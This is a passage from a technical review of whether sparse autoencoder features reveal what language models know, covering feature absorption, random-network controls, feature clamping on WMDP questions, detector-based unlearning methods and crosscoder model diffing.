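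Liu and Deng found that some features that promote no recognisable tokens strongly affect where the next layer's attention goes. Attention is the mechanism by which a model moves information from one token to another. They set each such feature to zero and compared the change in attention with the change from zeroing an ordinary feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. For features that affect what a token attends to, the typical change was at least 43 times as large as for the comparison feature. They ran the same kind of test on semantic features. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing the comparison feature did.

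Suppressing a feature that steers attention could disrupt text unrelated to the feature's label. The label "references to specific codes or identifiers" may be a fair summary of where feature 13170 is active without describing what CRISP disturbs by weakening it.

### Why another dictionary gives another list

A larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. Researchers call this feature splitting. One feature for infection might become separate features for influenza, hospital infections and vaccine trials. Ten suppressed features can therefore cover much less of a subject in a large dictionary than in a small one.

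Feature absorption is harder to notice. Tian and colleagues illustrate it with a "math" feature that stays inactive on text about algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature is active there. Training favours this arrangement because it lowers the penalty on feature strengths without worsening the reconstruction. Suppose the direction for mathematics in general is (1, 0), the direction for what is specific to algebra is (0, 1), and a text about algebra has the activation (1, 1). Two separate features reproduce this activation with strengths of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. If the algebra feature instead points along (0.71, 0.71), it reproduces the activation alone with a strength of 1.41. A top-k rule has a similar effect to the penalty, because absorption frees one of the k places.

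Clamping the "math" feature wherever it is active would now miss algebra, even though the activation for algebra still contains the general mathematical component. Similarly, a feature labelled "viruses" could be inactive on texts about a virus that has its own feature, and a reader couldn't tell this from the label.

Sparse autoencoders can also learn different features when only the random starting values of their weights differ, as Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). In dictionaries of 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Top-k autoencoders varied more between runs than those with a strength penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses.

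*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) makes the result less worrying. Individual unstable features rarely reappear in another run, but as a group they lie in regions of the activation space that do reappear. For example, two runs may learn different pairs of directions that span the same plane. Removing the whole plane would then have the same effect with either dictionary, but removing one feature would not. This supports suppressing a subspace, as SSPU does, though a subspace spanned by hundreds of directions is much harder to name than a single feature.

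Better training can reduce the differences between runs. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the encoder and decoder being free to vary independently, and its revised procedure made separate runs on Gemma-2-2B considerably more alike. Agreement between runs is still only a minimum requirement. The same paper warns that another type of sparse autoencoder appeared stable because its runs started with shared initial weights.

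CRISP used one public dictionary for each model, so nobody knows whether flowers and financial crises would appear on a list made with a second one. Repeating the selection with two or three dictionaries would take little effort and would show which themes come from the model and which come from a particular dictionary's training run.

### Readable features from a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features can get good labels even if the model has learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, they marked tokens in a text and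 asked the language model whether the marks fell where the feature was active.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that replaced every token's usual input vector with fresh noise scored close to chance, so the scoring method did not score everything highly. Something in ordinary text evidently survives a random network well enough to produce features with good labels.

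Heap and colleagues suggest that the input is already sparse because most words are rare, and that random weights largely preserve this sparsity. They then measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and the results support this idea. In the random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained model, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract properties of the text, but the standard scores did not reflect this difference.

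The result is weaker for small models. Earlier work found that labelling scores separate trained from random networks when the model has only one layer, and Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap in their smallest models. Another earlier study found that sparse autoencoders extract much more structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues argue that chess is a poor guide to language, since useful chess concepts need not be rare the way words are. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

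*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with ones in which either the encoder or the decoder kept its random initial weights. On a test of recognising concepts from five features at a time, the partly random ones scored only 3% to 8% lower. So even when the model itself is trained, a decent score depends less on the learned features than one might assume.

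Sensible labels therefore don't prove that the features found in unlearning research are real. A feature labelled "viral infections" may respond mainly to the word "virus", and a random network could supply a feature like that. Testing the feature on texts that discuss an infection without the usual words would help show whether it responds to those words or to something more abstract. Interventions such as Liu and Deng's are stronger evidence than labels because they measure an effect on the trained model's predictions, and a random network has no sensible predictions to affect.

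### Knowledge without a feature of its own

The problems above concern features that exist, but a fact may also have no feature of its own. As the previous section explained, a sparse autoencoder gains little in training from capturing a concept with low energy. Energy is the squared length averaged over all tokens, so a rare concept has low energy even if it is strong when it appears. Suppose one concept contributes a length of 10 on one token in 100,000, which gives it an energy of 0.001, and another contributes a length of 1 on every tenth token, which gives it an energy of 0.1. The autoencoder gains only a hundredth as much from capturing the rare concept, even though that concept is ten times as strong when it appears.

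Zehavi and colleagues measured the gap of about 329 to 1 on what remained of the forget text without the background, so it doesn't give the energy of the facts themselves. But it was much larger than the gap they got by splitting the same data at random, which suggests that it reflects more than the measuring procedure. They also point out that a concept can contribute very little energy and still matter to the model.

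Zehavi and colleagues published SCALPEL, their method with the additional training loss, in September 2026. They tested it on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors, whom a model knows about only from fine-tuning on that set. Each author to be forgotten is a separate target. They generated many versions of each target author's material, using 16 kinds of rewriting and translation into French, Spanish or German and back, and kept names, dates and titles unchanged.

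The added loss compares lists of feature strengths. For a token i from one author's texts, it is

ℓ(i) = −log( P / (P + N) )

P is the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over other tokens about the same author, and N is the same sum over background tokens, which come from retained authors or Wikipedia. Similarity is the cosine between two lists of strengths and here lies between 0 and 1, and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.5 and one token of each kind, the loss is 0.69 if both have a similarity of 0.9 to token i. If the similarity to the background token drops to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.18.

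SCALPEL also divides the dictionary into a block for shared structure and a block for the targets. It selects features only from the target block, by the ratio of their average strength on the author to that on the background, and subtracts their contribution wherever they are active while the model runs.

In an ordinary sparse autoencoder on Qwen, the five most selective features for each author were on average only 1.9 times as strong on that author as on the background. Adding the new loss raised the ratio to 4.0, and the two-block version reached 24.5. The next table shows how this affected unlearning. The score is the probability of correct answers, averaged over two comparison sets, minus the probability on the forget set, so higher is better.

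| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| With the contrastive loss | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL with two blocks | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

These are the best scores found while tuning each method, so they somewhat overstate performance, but that can't explain gaps this large on Qwen and Llama. In repeated runs with fixed settings, SCALPEL again did much better than the ordinary autoencoder and about as well as RMU. The ordinary autoencoder did reach 0.313 on Gemma, which is consistent with the authors' caution that the energy argument describes an incentive and doesn't rule anything out.

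Selectivity is an imperfect guide to success. On Qwen, the two-block version's features were about six times as selective as those of the simpler contrastive version, but it scored no better. Zehavi and colleagues note that their ratio ignores the direction in which a feature moves the activation, and that features with similar ratios can have different effects.

The new features are not always specific to one author either, since several of the forgotten authors shared features. The loss allows this because it contrasts each author with retained authors and Wikipedia, but not with other authors on the forget list. A feature selected for one novelist may therefore apply to several, and naming it after that novelist would repeat the kind of mistake that may have been made with feature 11127.

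The test was also fairly easy in some respects, because the models were small and the facts had come from recent fine-tuning. SCALPEL also requires users to know what to look for, so it can help them examine a known target but can't reveal knowledge that nobody thought to list.

### What an absent feature shows

A topic may be missing from a subject's list of suppressed features for several reasons. The model may know nothing about the topic. The dictionary may have a suitable feature that the selection rule passed over, or the topic may be part of a feature with a misleading label. A more specific feature may have absorbed the topic. The dictionary may also have captured the topic poorly, in which case some of the information may be in the reconstruction error.

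The TOFU experiment shows how badly the first inference can fail. Zehavi and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on the TOFU authors and checked that their responses about those authors differed from those of models that had never seen them. Yet the ordinary dictionary for Qwen had no feature that was strongly selective for the authors. A dictionary trained with a different loss on activations from the same layer did have such features, so the activations contained the information.

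A missing feature is more useful for predicting the effects of an intervention than for judging what the model knows. If a dictionary has no selective feature for a target, suppressing the nearest features will probably damage other knowledge too, as the low scores of the ordinary autoencoder on Qwen and Llama suggest. To treat the absence as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, a researcher would have to show that the same dictionary has features for comparable facts the model is known to have, preferably in several training runs. Without that control, asking the model an ordinary question gives better evidence of what it knows.

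## Do the suppressed features hold the knowledge or only recognise the topic?

To answer a question about yellow fever, a model has to recognise the topic and then recall a particular fact, such as which insect carries the disease. A feature labelled "yellow fever" could be involved in either step, and we can't tell which from the label alone.

If the feature carries the fact about yellow fever, setting it to zero should make the model unsure of the answer but leave its knowledge of other facts about the disease intact. Shifting the activations by the same amount in an unrelated direction should do less damage. If the feature only marks the topic, setting it to zero may change nothing, because the model can retrieve the fact without it. Clamping the feature to a large negative value could still spoil the answer by disrupting whatever the model computes on text about yellow fever. But then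 an equal shift in an unrelated direction should do about as much damage, and accuracy should fall as much on harmless questions about the disease as on hazardous ones.

Suppressing the recognition signal can also block recall without removing the fact, if later layers retrieve the fact only when the signal is present.

### Recognising a name without knowing anything about it

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that separate recognition from recall unusually well. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, and for the reverse. The best of these features distinguished known from unknown names in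 all four categories. In Gemma-2-2B, a known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan", and an unknown-name feature is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma-2-2B decline almost every question in a test on obscure names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The known-name feature made the model behave as if it recognised the name, but supplied no facts.

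Adding the unknown-name direction and removing it had opposite effects in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments. When they edited the weights so that no layer could write along this direction, refusals became much rarer. The vectors they added were about twice as long as the activations, which could have disrupted the model, but general disruption would not explain the opposite effects.

They also traced part of the mechanism. Early attention heads combine the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads move the person's attributes from there to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The unknown-name feature reduces the later heads' attention to the name, so it can block the retrieval of facts that it doesn't contain. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) bases its unlearning method on features of this kind.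 If such a feature is active for a famous person's name, the model may fail to answer questions about them even though the facts are still in its weights.

A feature's depth in the model gives another hint about its role. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features from output features, and they scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models for both roles. The input score measures how closely the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens it promotes. The output score measures how much strengthening the feature raises the probability of those promoted tokens. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Few features scored high on both. In one example, a feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and almost no output score. Strengthening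 it strongly only made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary".

Most experiments that clamp features for unlearning use early or middle layers, where features mainly detect patterns in the input. This suggests that the suppressed features recognise the topic rather than hold the knowledge. The evidence is not conclusive, because the output score only measures whether a feature promotes its own top tokens, and a feature that promotes none of them could still help a later layer retrieve a fact.

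### Feature 9163 and one question

Farrell and colleagues examined one feature closely, the evolution feature (number 9163) from layer 9 of gemma-2b-it's 18 layers. They clamped it on question 841 of WMDP's biosecurity section, which is about antibiotic resistance in the bacteria of bats. The correct option is A.

Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, but between about −10 and −20 the model became almost certain of a wrong answer. The probability moved from option A to a single other option, C. When Farrell and colleagues clamped the feature as low as −200, the answer stayed much the same, but the damage to predictions on ordinary web text grew by several orders of magnitude, from almost nothing. Scores on unrelated MMLU questions didn't drop at any clamp value down to −30.

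Setting feature 9163 to zero did not hurt the model's performance, although it should have if the feature carried the fact. On question 841, the feature responds mainly to the words of option A, the correct answer. The clamp acts only on tokens where the feature is active, so it distorts the model's processing of that option and leaves the other three mostly intact. The model might then reject option A regardless of its knowledge about bats. Having the model write its answer without seeing any options could test this. Farrell and colleagues did look at some written completions, but their main results rest on multiple choice.

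They also clamped other, randomly chosen features that were active on the same question. Some had no effect, and some changed the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere. Only the biology-related features changed the answer with few side effects. This shows that biology features are well suited to changing the answer selectively, but a pure topic detector would be too, because clamping a feature that is rarely active outside biology disturbs little else.

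### What the 24 orderings can and cannot rule out

Farrell and colleagues asked the clamped model question 841 with its four options in all 24 possible orders, and it answered wrongly in 19 and correctly in five. A model that always picks the same letter would be right in six orders, because the correct option appears in each position six times, and a model that guesses at random would be right in about six. A model that had replaced the fact with a firm false belief would never be right. Five is close to the figure for guessing, yet in the order described above the model was almost certain of its wrong answer. The count alone doesn't show whether the model was guessing at random or favouring one letter. For other features and questions, the clamp produced wrong answers in as few as two orders or as many as 24.

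The filter described earlier uses the same 24 orderings, and it kept only the 172 biosecurity questions that the unaltered model got right in every one. If every answer were an independent guess, a question would pass about once in 280 trillion tries. But the filter only catches guesses that depend on position. The longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biosecurity questions, so a model that always chose the longest option would pass the filter on that 42% without knowing any biology.

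Gemma-2b-it does use clues of this kind. It tends to pick "All of the above", which is usually right in WMDP, even when that option comes first. Farrell and colleagues also removed the questions and showed the model only the answer options. It still chose correctly in all 24 orders of the options for 39 of the 172 questions, and in at least 20 orders for 72. If clamping features makes the model get these questions wrong, it may have disrupted a test-taking habit rather than the model's knowledge.

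The filter also means that any disturbance can only lower the score, because the unaltered model answers all the remaining questions correctly. On an unfiltered test, noise would also turn some wrong answers into right ones. Farrell and colleagues partly dealt with this by filtering their MMLU questions in the same way. That helps distinguish forgetting from general damage, but not from damage that occurs only when biology features are active.

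### Does the direction of the push matter?

Where feature 9163 reaches its maximum strength of 10.88, clamping it to −20 changes the activation by 30.88. Removing the feature's contribution accounts for 10.88 of that change, and the other 20 is a new push in the opposite direction. On a token where the feature's strength is 3, removal accounts for only 13% of the change. If removal alone does nothing but the whole change flips the answer, the push probably causes much of the effect.

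One objection is that zero ablation can leave part of the signal in place, as the two-dimensional example showed, so the negative value may only be cancelling the rest. The clamp would then still work by removing information. But in that case the model should become undecided among the four options as the signal disappears, and in the sweep the probability moved from A to C. Also, if cancellation were the explanation, a push along some other direction should fail.

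Farrell and colleagues tested that prediction by swapping the decoder directions. The original features still determined when to intervene, but the clamp acted on a randomly chosen feature. Arditi and Chughtai had suggested that RMU works partly by detecting harmful prompts and then overwriting the activations with a large vector, and Farrell and colleagues worried that clamping might do the same.

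Replacing the original directions with random ones made forgetting much weaker in gemma-2-2b-it and worsened its predictions on web text. In gemma-2b-it, the model with feature 9163, random directions worked as well as the original ones, so the features there seem to have triggered a disturbance whose direction hardly mattered.

The two tests differed in more than the model, so it is hard to say what caused the difference in results. The gemma-2-2b-it test used layer 3, a public dictionary and features chosen by how often they were active. The gemma-2b-it test used layer 9, Farrell and colleagues' own dictionary and features chosen for their contribution to the answers. The gemma-2-2b-it result does rule out the simplest explanation for that model, that any large push would have the same effect. It doesn't show that the original directions encode facts, since later layers may just be more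 sensitive to changes along them.

In image generators, even removing a feature can disturb the model. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cassano and colleagues found sparse autoencoders good at locating concepts in these models, but that ablating the features pushed the activations outside their normal range and left artefacts in the images. Cassano and colleagues ended up using the features only to find the right patches of the image, which they then swapped.

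### The LLaDA audit

Seo and Kim's audit of LLaDA-8B-Instruct has the most thorough controls. At the strong setting, the selected directions lowered the cybersecurity score more than random ones did. The table also covers the model's written replies to 100 of the cybersecurity questions. A valid reply clearly names an option. The last column gives the median total probability the model assigned to the letters A to D.

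| Directions weakened | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | Correct replies | Valid replies | Empty replies | Probability of A–D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.03 | 26 | 78 | 0 | 97.97 |
| Selected features | 26.82 | 3 | 4 | 91 | 0.22 |
| Random directions | 32.36 | 7 | 10 | 90 | 0.43 |

After the training, the model would almost never have written any of the four answer letters, so the multiple-choice score depended on small differences among very unlikely tokens. On these 100 questions, the version with selected features got 27 right by multiple choice, but its written replies to 24 of those were empty. Guessing would get about 25 right, so the correct answers don't show that the knowledge survived.

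Seo and Kim suspect that their training loss contributed to the collapse. One of its terms preserved the relative probabilities of the four answer letters on MMLU questions but put no limit on how far their total could fall. That would also help explain why the MMLU score held up so much better than the written replies. Even at the weakest of the five settings, 28 replies were empty with selected features and 34 with random directions. The cybersecurity scores were almost equal, at 38.0% and 38.1%.

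The selected directions had a stronger effect at the strong setting, possibly just because training pushed harder on them. All conditions used the same penalty coefficient, but the training signal is proportional to how much of the activation lies along the chosen directions. In a later set of runs, Seo and Kim found 23% to 34% more activation along the selected directions than along random ones, depending on the layer.

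They corrected for this in the comparison at weak suppression, with three training runs for each condition. Random directions had already matched the selected features without the correction. With an equal initial push, the random directions lowered the cybersecurity score to 40.5%, compared with 41.2% for the selected features, but did slightly more damage on MMLU (63.3% against 63.6%). Written replies to MMLU questions were correct 52% of the time with the random directions and 41% with the selected features, though each run was tested on only 25 questions.

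One exploratory run suggests that selecting features works better than using random directions. With a newly trained dictionary for layer 16, the selected features lowered the cybersecurity score to 40.2%, while matched random directions with a larger coefficient left it at 42.6%, with nearly the same MMLU score. But Seo and Kim ran this only once, after seeing earlier results, and the selected features also left fewer valid replies.

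A model that gives empty replies on one subject has not necessarily lost features that belong to that subject. In the three-run test, every condition, including the random ones, produced more empty written replies on cybersecurity than on MMLU. With random dictionary features, 79% of cybersecurity replies were empty, compared with 31% on MMLU. This is probably because the training penalised activity on cybersecurity texts in every condition, so the model learned to fail on that subject regardless of which directions it had to weaken.

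Seo and Kim also measured the mismatch between a feature's strength and the activation along its direction. Suppose the activation along a feature's direction is 2 on a forget text and −3 on a retain text. The encoder turns negative values into zero, so the strengths are 2 and 0, and the feature seems to belong to the forget set. But the energy along the direction, which is the square of the component, is 4 on the forget text and 9 on the retain text. Seo and Kim found this pattern at two of the three stages of writing they measured, where the selected features were stronger on forget texts but the activations had more energy along the same directions on retain texts.

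### Features that change while the model writes

LLaDA starts with a fully masked reply and uncovers it step by step. Seo and Kim selected features at three stages, when 32, 16 and 4 of the reply's 32 positions were still masked. As noted earlier, the lists from early and late stages had much less in common than two lists from the same stage. The features' regions of activation space also differed, so the later lists don't just divide the same region differently. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap between these regions was 0.67 to 0.71 within a stage and 0.29 to 0.45 between early and late stages.

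The lists of features may differ between stages because the input changes, and not because the knowledge moves from one group of features to another. Early on, every position in the reply is a mask, and later most are words. Features that respond to masks or to visible text would produce different lists even if the facts stayed in one place.

Seo and Kim tested whether the stages matter for forgetting. They suppressed each stage's own features, then assigned the feature lists to the wrong stages. Correct assignment lowered the cybersecurity score by 0.70 points more than wrong assignment at one suppression strength and 0.40 more at another, but both 95% intervals included zero. If each stage's features held the knowledge in use at that stage, the wrong assignment should do noticeably worse. The intervals are wide enough to allow a modest benefit from correct assignment, so this is only weak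 evidence against the idea.

### Features as detectors

Some of the most effective methods use features to detect the topic and then do something else, so they don't rely on the idea that features hold knowledge.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* describes two methods. One of them, *Refusal Clamp*, is the clearest case of using features only to recognise the topic. It monitors ten features in layer 7 of gemma-2-2b, most of them with labels about viruses, epidemics and public health. If any of the ten exceeds a strength of 0.05, the method clamps a different feature, labelled "refusal", to −500 and leaves the ten topic features unchanged. The other method, *Clamp Prime*, clamps five topic features to −300.

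| Version of gemma-2-2b | WMDP biosecurity (%) | Four MMLU subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.60 | 57.10 |
| RMU | 31.50 | 58.34 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.85 | 55.17 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.18 | 53.52 |

Refusal Clamp lowered the biosecurity score the most without suppressing any biology features. The only feature it suppressed was labelled as refusal, so nobody could tell from a list of suppressed features what the model had stopped answering. Even that entry would mislead, because if the label is right, a large negative value pushes the model away from refusal. In a small adversarial test on one question, the topic features identified the subject and the clamp then made the model produce gibberish. A model trained with RMU also produced gibberish.

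Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), from Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, looks at the whole prompt before it intervenes. For a prompt x, it computes

ρ(x) = (tokens on which at least one selected feature is active) / (all tokens)

and compares the result with a threshold set on the retain set, usually at the 95th percentile. Suppose selected features are active on 10 tokens of a 40-token question, so ρ is 0.25, and 95% of retain passages have a ρ below 0.1. DSG then clamps all the selected features to a large negative value on every token. If ρ is below the threshold, it leaves the model alone.

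Muhamed and colleagues tested gemma-2-2b-it on the 522 biosecurity questions that passed the 24-ordering filter. Its score fell from 100% to 29.6% with DSG, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for Farrell and colleagues' method, while all three kept about 99% on filtered MMLU questions. Much of the improvement came from when DSG clamps the features. Clamping the same features wherever each was active also lowered the MMLU score when the clamps were strong. DSG avoided this by waiting for evidence from the whole prompt before clamping.

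They argue from the autoencoder's squared reconstruction error that their features also causally influence the model's answers. For a feature j with strength z_j and direction d_j, the gradient of this error with respect to d_j is −2 z_j e, where e is the error vector, so its squared length grows with z_j². A strong feature therefore matters for reconstructing the activation. Concluding that it also affects the language model's answer requires further assumptions, because a feature that later layers ignore could have just as large a gradient.

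Another of their experiments fits better with the idea that the features only recognise the topic. They searched Neuronpedia's labels for "Biology", took the 20 most relevant features and used no forget or retain texts, apart from trying several thresholds. This still did better than both RMU and the method from Farrell and colleagues. A search for "Biology" can find features that indicate when a prompt is about biology, but it is unlikely to have located hazardous facts in particular.

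The choice of MMLU subjects hides the damage such a switch could do to related knowledge. For biosecurity, the control questions covered history, computer science, geography and human ageing. For cybersecurity, Muhamed and colleagues replaced computer science with biology. Both sets left out the neighbouring subject, so a method that disabled all of biology or all of computing could have scored equally well. On the biosecurity test, DSG lost about two points on human ageing, the closest of the four subjects to biology, and nothing on the others.

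ARIA, the method in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, takes the idea furthest by using features only to detect the forgotten topic, without suppressing any of them or changing the model's weights. It summarises each feature by how often it is active, its maximum strength and its maximum over the first 64 tokens of the reply. A linear classifier combines these numbers, and if it detects the topic, ARIA replaces the model's answer with "I don't know".

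On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, ARIA brought two small models from about 32% to 0%. Guessing would score far higher than zero, so the intervention blocked even lucky guesses. The models' MMLU scores fell by only 0.5 and 1.4 points. On TOFU, one measure compares a model's relative probabilities for true and false answers with those of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. A perfect match scores 100%. ARIA scored 0.01%, and the weight-based methods scored 1.4% to 3.7%.

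The paper also gives two bounds on what can go wrong:

expected leakage ≤ (share of forget cases missed) × (largest possible leakage)

expected damage ≤ (share of retain cases flagged) × (largest possible damage)

The first bound assumes that the replacement answer leaks nothing. Both bounds depend only on the detector's errors, so they don't show where the model stores the facts. If the detector misses 2% of forget cases, the expected leakage is at most 2% of the maximum, whether the monitored features carry the knowledge or only correlate with it.

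Some of ARIA's features don't even recognise the topic. The paper traced several false alarms on retain questions to feature 33029, which responds to assertive openings such as "The correct answer is". These openings are common in the cybersecurity training examples, so the classifier had learned to treat a style of answering as a sign of the subject. A feature can therefore help a method reach a perfect forgetting score even if it is unrelated to the knowledge in question.

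The success of these three methods is good evidence that dictionaries contain features that recognise a subject, or something that usually accompanies it, but it does not show whether those features also carry facts about the subject. A filter that blocked every question containing the word "virus" would lower the biosecurity score too, without containing any knowledge of virology. But a feature could both mark a topic and contribute to recall. Testing whether a feature carries facts requires intervening on that feature and comparing the result with suitable controls.

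### Controls for a claim about knowledge

At a minimum, the controls should include random features from the same dictionary, matched for how often they are active on the forget set, because clamping a rarely active feature has little effect. The decoder swap is a stricter control because it keeps the timing of the intervention and changes only its direction. Random directions from the whole activation space are also worth adding, since the LLaDA audit's two random controls led to different conclusions about the selected features.

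The comparison should also disturb the activations equally in each condition, because the same clamp value or penalty coefficient can change them by very different amounts. Seo and Kim equalised the disturbance at the start of training, but the conditions can diverge afterwards. It would be better to compare them at the same final MMLU score as well, and on harmless questions from the target's own field. Every such comparison should include zero ablation, because it only removes the feature's contribution.

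Finally, the researcher should check that the model still gives valid answers by having it write replies, counting the empty and garbled ones, and reporting the total probability of the answer letters along with the multiple-choice score. A model that writes fluently about yellow fever but can no longer name the insect that carries it has plausibly lost access to that fact. If zeroing one feature had that effect, and equally large changes along random directions did not, that would be real evidence that the feature takes part in recall. Of the unlearning experiments described here, only the one by Seo and Kim included random features, a matched push and a check of written answers, and it found no consistent advantage for the selected features.

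## What do features show when unlearning has changed the weights?

Most unlearning methods, including RMU, change a model's weights without using features, so researchers have to find out afterwards which features became weaker. They can run the original model's sparse autoencoder on the changed model, or train a crosscoder on both models.

### The original dictionary on the changed model

A researcher can reuse the original model's autoencoder without training a new one. They run the same texts through both models, encode both sets of activations with that autoencoder, and compare each feature's strength before and after unlearning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applied this method to ordinary fine-tuning, using public autoencoders for the original Gemma 3 1B to compare it with versions fine-tuned separately on four tasks. The paper argues that because the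 autoencoder stays the same, any difference in feature strengths reflects a real change in the model.

A feature can look weaker after unlearning even if the model still represents the concept just as strongly. Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0) and a strength of 5 on some text, so it contributes (5, 0) to the activation. Training then turns the direction to (0.6, 0.8), and the concept now contributes (3, 4), which also has length 5. An encoder that reads along the old direction gives 3, so the feature looks 40% weaker. If the direction had turned by a right angle, the encoder would give 0 and the feature would seem to have vanished.

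The autoencoder also becomes less accurate as the activations drift away from those it learned to reconstruct. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) analyses a simplified, linear autoencoder, in which a frozen dictionary's extra error grows as the directions that matter for reconstruction move further. Retraining the dictionary can remove that extra error, but it doesn't guarantee that individual features stay the same, so the old labels may no longer fit.

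An autoencoder trained on the original model often still works well after mild changes to the weights. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released public autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, took autoencoders trained on a base model and tested them on its instruction-tuned version. Replacing the tuned model's activations with these autoencoders' reconstructions hurt its predictions only slightly more than using autoencoders made for the tuned model. The paper speculates that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports a similar result for compressed models. A classifier using the five best features from the original autoencoder was 86.9% accurate, compared with 85.1% for a newly trained autoencoder.

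RMU changes activations substantially on the forget set. The encoder there receives something close to a large random vector, and its output depends on which features' encoder directions happen to lie near that vector. A top-k rule makes this worse because unrelated features can displace relevant ones. If the dictionary allows 32 active features per token and the random vector strongly activates 32 unrelated ones, a virology feature drops to zero even if its own signal has not changed. A researcher should therefore measure the reconstruction error separately on the forget set and on general text, and distrust the list of suppressed features wherever the error has risen sharply.

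Results from *SAeUron* (2025) on an image generator suggest that an autoencoder can be much less effective on material it wasn't trained on. When the autoencoder was trained on only half of 50 artistic styles, the method's unlearning accuracy was 99.8% for those styles and 51.0% for the others. This is only an analogy for an unlearned model, because the test used styles that were new to the autoencoder but did not change the generator's weights.

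### One code and two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder. For each token, it takes the original model's activation h_old and the changed model's activation h_new and encodes them together:

z = σ(W_old h_old + W_new h_new + b)

A separate decoder then reconstructs each model's activation from the same strengths:

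ĥ_old = b_old + z_1 d_1,old + z_2 d_2,old + …

ĥ_new = b_new + z_1 d_1,new + z_2 d_2,new + …

So each feature has one strength per token but two directions, one for each model. Training reduces both reconstruction errors while keeping few features active. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the original model's activations, its direction in the changed model should shrink towards zero. The usual measure of this is the relative decoder norm, where the norm of a direction is its length:

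R_j = ‖d_j,old‖ / (‖d_j,old‖ + ‖d_j,new‖)

A feature with norms of 1.0 in the original model and 0.25 in the unlearned one has R = 1.0 / 1.25 = 0.8, and a reader would call it mostly lost. Equal norms give R = 0.5. If the norms are 0.25 and 1.0, R is 0.2 and the feature has gained influence. When the feature with R = 0.8 has a strength of 4 on a token, it adds a vector of length 4 to the reconstruction for the original model and one of length 1 to the reconstruction for the unlearned model.

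Some studies use a different scale. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between the two norms by the larger norm, then rescales the result so that 0 means specific to the original model and 1 means specific to the changed one. The paper classes a feature as specific to the original model only if it scores below 0.1, and as shared only if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6. The feature with norms of 1.0 and 0.25 scores 0.125, so it would belong to neither group.

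Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The features formed three clear clusters by relative norm. One contained features shared by both models, and the other two contained features specific to each model, between four and five thousand per model. They expected the model-specific features to be ones "learned, or forgotten" in fine-tuning, but could not readily interpret most of them. Almost all the shared features pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions had a very low or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way. The relative norm alone would not reveal such a change, because it compares only the lengths of a feature's two vectors.

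### What the shared strength hides

Because both models share each feature's strength, a crosscoder does not show which of them made the feature active. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 on 100 tokens and a direction of length 1 in the original model. After one kind of unlearning, the concept might contribute a quarter as much as before on every token. After another, it might contribute fully on 25 tokens and nothing on the other 75. For the second case, the length n of the new direction that best fits the activations minimises

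25(1 − n)² + 75n²

and the minimum is at n = 0.25. In the first case n is also 0.25, so R is 0.8 in both. Yet a model that has lost the concept on three quarters of the texts and kept it intact on the rest is very different from one in which the concept is faint everywhere.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, which studies a training method in which a small student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. They trained crosscoders on the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. The student's decoder norms barely differed before and after training, but in one setting a feature that is active on the word "Wait" was active 35% less often after training.

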